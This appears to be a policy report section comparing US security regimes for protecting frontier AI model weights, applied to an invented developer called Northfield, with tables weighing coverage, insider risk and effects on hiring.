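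LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed covering models capable of catastrophic harm, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. The Decoder reports that the framework includes security requirements for weights and infrastructure, whistleblower protections and civil penalties for false statements. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious security incident. That may suit a full account of what went wrong, but it is too long for a first warning about stolen weights. Operators must report a missing select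 agent immediately, and the RAND sketch of an AI regime allows 72 hours.

### Amodei's November proposal

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and controls on the pace of progress. Several of these measures would affect how developers protect weights, though none is a security standard.

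Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The government could block training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

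Amodei prefers to control the pace with capability thresholds that a model may cross only with matching safety and security. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train. This timing is right for protecting weights, because a developer needs its defences in place before training starts. Anthropic voluntarily tried something similar when it postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. It said that no incident had prompted the delay.

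The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. They could notice a broken alarm long before a yearly audit. But noticing faults was not enough at Y-12, so evaluators also need the power to get them repaired, or direct contact with someone who has that power. Because evaluators are insiders too, those who check security should be able to read the access logs but not copy the weights. Anyone who needs more access than that should go through the same vetting as the developer's staff.

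According to Parekh, Amodei's plan would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits, so developers would still face a legal threat that Coyle's approach to chemical plants would reduce. The plan would also leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and those rules would survive if Congress let the federal ones expire. But a state can't easily share secret intelligence about foreign spies or run clearance investigations, so a state law would be a poor substitute for the federal government's part of a security baseline.

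Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published a plan on the same day that included shared limits on AI capabilities but, as Parekh notes, no role for the government and no enforcement. That plan would leave the security of model weights as it is now, because each company would still decide how far to rely on its rivals' good behaviour for protection.

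### Would the rules entrench the largest developers?

Smaller developers fear that security rules will protect the market leaders. Nolan (2026) reports their complaint that the White House's unpublished framework amounts to a licensing regime that the largest companies helped shape. Trahan's related objection is that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Mitch and colleagues found that small health care providers struggled even to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires.

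The concern that security requirements favor large developers is sound, because many security costs are no lower for a smaller company. Suppose baseline security costs $100 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $200 million. The smaller company might sell itself to a larger one or give up frontier work. Large developers that support regulation may sincerely believe in it and still benefit from the burden it puts on smaller competitors.

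One answer is to require less of small companies. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's requirements rise with the size of the developer. This makes sense for paperwork, such as published risk reports, but it is a bad way to decide how well to guard weights, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the size of its developer. Thieves would also learn which companies had dangerous models and lighter rules.

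The government could instead base the required protection on how dangerous the model is, and the financial help on the company's size. It could test small developers' defences and screen their staff for free, and pay part of the cost of space in a data center that already meets the standard. If three small developers each faced the $100 million bill and the government paid 80% of it, the help would cost $240 million a year. Some taxpayers would reasonably object to spending that much on three companies that hope to become very rich. A developer could therefore repay the help out of later profits, or train a less dangerous model that needs less protection.

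## Applying each regime to one AI developer: a worked comparison

Northfield is an invented AI developer with 4,000 staff. Of them, 300 can access the weights of its closed models, including 120 who are not US citizens. A foreign state's investment fund owns 10% of the shares but has no board seat. Northfield has four data centers, all in the United States. One trains models, two run a chatbot for millions of users, and the fourth runs a separate copy of a model for classified Defense Department work.

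Northfield's best model took 5×10^25 operations to train, and its weights fill 4 terabytes. Tests suggest the model could replace scarce experts in developing biological weapons, so it belongs in the high class of the illustrative statement for model weights.

### Is 120 a realistic number?

Several regimes would exclude most non-citizens, so their share of the 300 matters a great deal. Company figures on foreign staff are not public (Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*), so any estimate has to start from broader data.

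The most quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, with China the most common place of origin. That group includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have since become citizens. About 74% of the leading researchers held university posts while publishing their work, so the 70% figure is only a loose guide to company staff.

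Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, reports that international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at US universities over the past decade. Some of them will have left the country or gained citizenship. The foreign-born share can be even higher among top researchers. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that all 11 researchers Meta named for its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

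People with access to weights also include administrators and technicians, who are probably more likely than researchers to be citizens. If 100 of the 300 people with access at Northfield are researchers, and 60% of the researchers and 30% of the others are non-citizens, then 120 of the 300 are non-citizens. The overall share of 40% is therefore plausible, but a citizens-only rule would remove 60 of the 100 researchers.

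### Facility clearance

Northfield already has a facility clearance for its classified work. The clearance covers the fourth data center, the network there and the employees with personnel clearances. The fund's 10% stake would probably require only a board resolution, because the fund cannot appoint a director.

All 300 people keep their access to the commercial weights, because the rules don't cover unclassified weights. The classified copy is also separate from the rest of the business. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). An inspector at Northfield's fourth site would also learn almost nothing about security at the other three.

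If Congress required clearances for commercial weights too, at most 180 of the 300 could keep access. A top secret clearance already takes about eight months. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows DCSA's pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

Many applicants would not have to wait that long. According to the Council's incomplete data, about 80% of people going through government vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, based on evidence such as a clear fingerprint check and a clean application form. But a spy would usually have both, so a preliminary check is unlikely to catch one.

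The government briefly tried something close to a citizens-only rule in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "by any foreign national", a phrase quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The order named only those two models, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out that foreign employees could therefore have kept using a newer model that the government did not know about.

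Northfield's 60 excluded researchers would still know how it trains its models. RAND warns that such knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it can leak through conversation. The exclusion rule is meant to prevent a leak, but it could cause a different one, since some of the 60 might take what they know to a competitor abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese companies as increasingly attractive to researchers, as they now offer the kind of frontier research that was hard to find in China five or ten years ago.

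### Chemical-style tiering

The chemical rules would not cover Northfield's weights even if they were still in force. If Congress revived them and added weights to the list, Northfield would have to report its best model, and a regulator would then score it.

Northfield would fall in the middle of RAND's compute tiers but in the top tier under a score based on consequences. All three commercial data centers hold copies, so each would need protection. The regulator might exempt the fourth data center, much as the chemical rules exempted sites that another agency already regulated.

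All 300 people with access would probably keep it after a terrorist watchlist check. Because operators described the attackers they were planning for, Northfield could plan for a criminal gang and leave out foreign intelligence services. It would need to hire a few security planners. The old deadlines for the report and the plan add up to about six months, not counting the time the regulator would take to score the model and approve the plan.

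### Select agent rules

These rules apply only to organizations that keep dangerous pathogens or toxins, such as anthrax, so they do not cover Northfield either. If they were extended to model weights, Northfield would have to register its three commercial data centers, the offices from which staff reach the weights, and all 300 people.

Suppose three of the 120 non-citizens come from countries on the terrorism list and have only temporary visas. The FBI check would bar them, and perhaps one other person for a criminal record, leaving 296 people. Northfield would also have to assess everyone's trustworthiness. If it hired five assessors and each completed three cases a week, the first round would take 20 weeks, and the FBI checks could run at the same time.

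California law would complicate the assessments. According to a Just Security article, an employer that buys an investigative report on an employee from an outside firm must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the employee request a copy, which could warn a spy. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the developer only a recommendation about access.

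All this would help against an untrustworthy employee but do little against a hacker who never enters the building.

### CMMC Level 2 and Level 3

Northfield must meet Level 2's 110 requirements wherever it handles controlled unclassified information for the Defense Department, but those requirements don't cover its commercial weights. A rule that treated closed weights as protected information might cover 600 of the company's machines, as in the earlier example, and all 300 people with access would keep it.

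GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*, a vendor's checklist, suggests allowing six to twelve months to reach CMMC Level 2. Northfield could then score itself or pay for an outside assessment. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* says private assessors are still working despite the suspension.

Even a perfect score would leave weaknesses. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that the standard behind Level 2, like other common ones, was not designed for AI training. One gap concerns checkpoints, the copies of the model a developer saves during training to restart after a fault. If Northfield saves one a day for 90 days and deletes none, it has 90 copies, and a thief needs only one of the last few. Another concerns the controllers staff use to manage servers remotely. An intruder who took them over could spread across the whole cluster.

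Level 3 is meant to protect against skilled, persistent hackers, and it requires a security centre staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave. Keeping three analysts on duty at all times would therefore mean hiring about 15. Reaching Level 3 might take a year to 18 months in all, though that is a guess.

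### Weapons-site policy

Northfield has no nuclear material, so DOE's policy does not apply to it. If the policy were adapted to protect model weights, it would be by far the most demanding of the regimes. Northfield would have to meet the illustrative statement's requirements for the high class, which assumes an attacker with 100 state specialists.

If the government also kept DOE's clearance rules, at most 180 people would retain access, always in pairs. The public chatbot would be a bigger problem, because the two data centers that run it hold the same weights as the training site and receive messages from millions of strangers. Northfield could not convincingly show that such a system would keep out 100 state hackers. It would probably have to withdraw its best model from the public and offer a weaker one.

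Northfield might need two to five years to comply, because it would have to isolate its training network and replace some hardware. Most DOE sites expected to need that long to prepare for the threat DOE defined in 2003. Northfield would train several more models in the meantime.

### SCIF standards

Any rooms where Northfield handles the most restricted intelligence are already SCIFs. The other three data centers could not become SCIFs without a government sponsor.

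Under the intelligence agencies' own rules, at most 180 people could enter unescorted. Each would need a top secret clearance with access to compartmented information, which takes six months to more than a year according to LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). The SL5 draft replaces clearances with five levels of private vetting, which would not automatically exclude non-citizens. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute but leave open whether it is good enough.

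Keeping two fully vetted people on site at all times, as the draft requires, would mean staffing two posts at each of three data centers, which would take about 30 employees. Northfield could probably refit an office within a year. Rebuilding a running data center would take perhaps two years or more, and it might be easier to build a new one. The finished rooms would protect against burglars and eavesdroppers much better than against hackers.

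### Seven criteria

The first row of the table is an assessment of each regime as it stands. The other rows are based on the assumption that Congress has extended the regime to Northfield's commercial weights with as few changes as possible.

| Criterion | Facility clearance | Chemical tiering | Select agent rules | CMMC | Weapons-site policy | SCIF standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of privately owned weights | Poor: only weights produced for classified work | None: the law lapsed, though possession was a good trigger | None: the list has only pathogens and toxins, but possession is again the trigger | Poor: follows government information, not weights | None: covers nuclear weapons and materials | Poor: needs a sponsor and protected intelligence |
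| Strength against states | Fair: examines owners and staff, but sets no attacker to test against | Weak: designed for terrorists, and operators describe their own attackers | Weak: does little about remote hacking | Weak at Level 2; fair at Level 3, which is only part of SL3 | Strong: names a capable attacker and tests against it | Mixed: good against entry and eavesdropping, weak against hacking |
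| Treatment of insiders | Good: deep investigation and continuous vetting | Weak: mainly a watchlist check | Good: the FBI and the employer both check, and the employer keeps watching | Weak: Level 3 leaves out two-person approval | Strong: nobody works alone | Weak: an authorised person can still misuse a terminal |
| Protection from tampering | Weak: aims mainly to prevent disclosure | Fair: the standards include sabotage | Weak: controls who has access, but not what they change | Weak at Level 2; fair at Level 3, which verifies important software | Good: keeping intruders out also stops sabotage, but not poisoned data | Fair: protects hardware, but not training data |
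| Effect on research and hiring | Severe: 120 people lose access | Light: the developer chooses its measures | Moderate: about four people lose access, and new staff must wait | Light at Level 2; moderate at Level 3, which needs more staff | Severe: 120 people lose access, and the public may lose the best model | Heavy: no phones, and no work from home |
| Speed of revision | Slow: five agencies share oversight of one regulation | Slow: cybersecurity guidance went over a decade without an update | Fair: agencies can change the list without a new law | Slow: still uses controls from 2020 | Fair: DOE can issue a new order, but sites need years to comply | Slow: buildings are hard to change |
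| Ease of checking | Fair: reviews are well established but too rare | Hard: an expert must judge each plan | Mixed: FBI results are clear, but employers' judgments vary | Easy to score, but self-assessed scores are unreliable | Hard: needs realistic mock attacks | Easy for walls and alarms, which an inspector can measure |

A total score would be misleading, because good checking cannot make up for a regime that never applies to the weights. The chemical and select agent rules are the only ones in which possession triggers the duties, and they are among the weakest against foreign states. A drafter therefore has to take the trigger from one of them and the protection from another regime. How much protection to add depends on what the government is most worried about.

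### Two combinations

The first combination in the table is for a government that prioritizes protection from foreign states, and the second is for one that prioritizes openness and speed.

| Decision | Foreign states first | Openness and speed first |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chemical rules: a report at 10^25 operations, then tiers based on consequences | Chemical rules: the same report, with most developers released after testing |
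| Attacker | Weapons-site policy: a state service with inside help, described in a classified document | Weapons-site policy: a written attacker, but a published one limited to criminals and a lone employee |
| Company | Industrial security: remedies for foreign shares, loans and contracts | Industrial security: disclosure of large foreign interests, with remedies only for control |
| People | Industrial security: clearances for a small core; weapons-site policy: no one works alone | Select agent rules: a government check and the employer's own assessment |
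| Rooms | SCIF standards: the training data center and the offices connected to it | SCIF standards: controlled entry and a phone ban in a few rooms |
| Networks | CMMC Level 3, with the omitted requirements restored and a limit on outgoing data | CMMC Level 2, with additions for checkpoints, server controllers and altered weights |
| Checking | Weapons-site policy: surprise attacks by government testers | CMMC's original plan: private assessors, but chosen by the regulator |

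Under the first combination, Northfield would choose a core of 90 people from its 180 citizens. About 30 would cover the data centers around the clock, and 60 would do research or run the systems. The other 210 would lose direct access, though many could still send questions to the model or work on smaller models.

Northfield would give up a lot for this protection. None of its 60 non-citizen researchers could work directly on the best model's weights, and neither could many of its citizens. Research on the model's internal workings would slow down. The public would get a weaker model until Northfield showed that its public sites could withstand the named attacker. Building everything would probably take at least two years, and the government would have to decide whether training could continue in the meantime.

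The government could reduce the harm to research by replacing clearances with investigations tailored to espionage, which would let some non-citizens into the core.

Testing would also have to change. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise in which CISA's hackers tested a federal agency's defences. If Northfield released a new model every four months, it could release two before such an exercise ended. The government would need shorter tests throughout the year as well as an occasional long one.

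The second combination would leave 296 people with access and keep the best model available to the public. Northfield could probably comply within a year, since it could vet its staff while improving its network. The government would need a new law to make the report and the checks compulsory, but it could start helping sooner. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) already directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, running joint attack exercises and helping to vet staff.

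A government that chose the second combination would also have to use export controls more predictably. An order like the one in June could immediately cut off all 120 non-citizens, however carefully Northfield had vetted them. Just Security recommends published rules that base a person's access on their contacts and conduct, with closer checks for more sensitive jobs. Export rules for some military technology already work partly this way, with companies screening foreign employees for substantial ties to certain countries.

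The second combination gives up protection against a determined foreign state. A leading intelligence service would have a good chance of getting past defences designed for criminals and a lone employee. That risk might be acceptable for an ordinary model, but Northfield's best model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the government could not undo the theft by tightening the rules afterwards.
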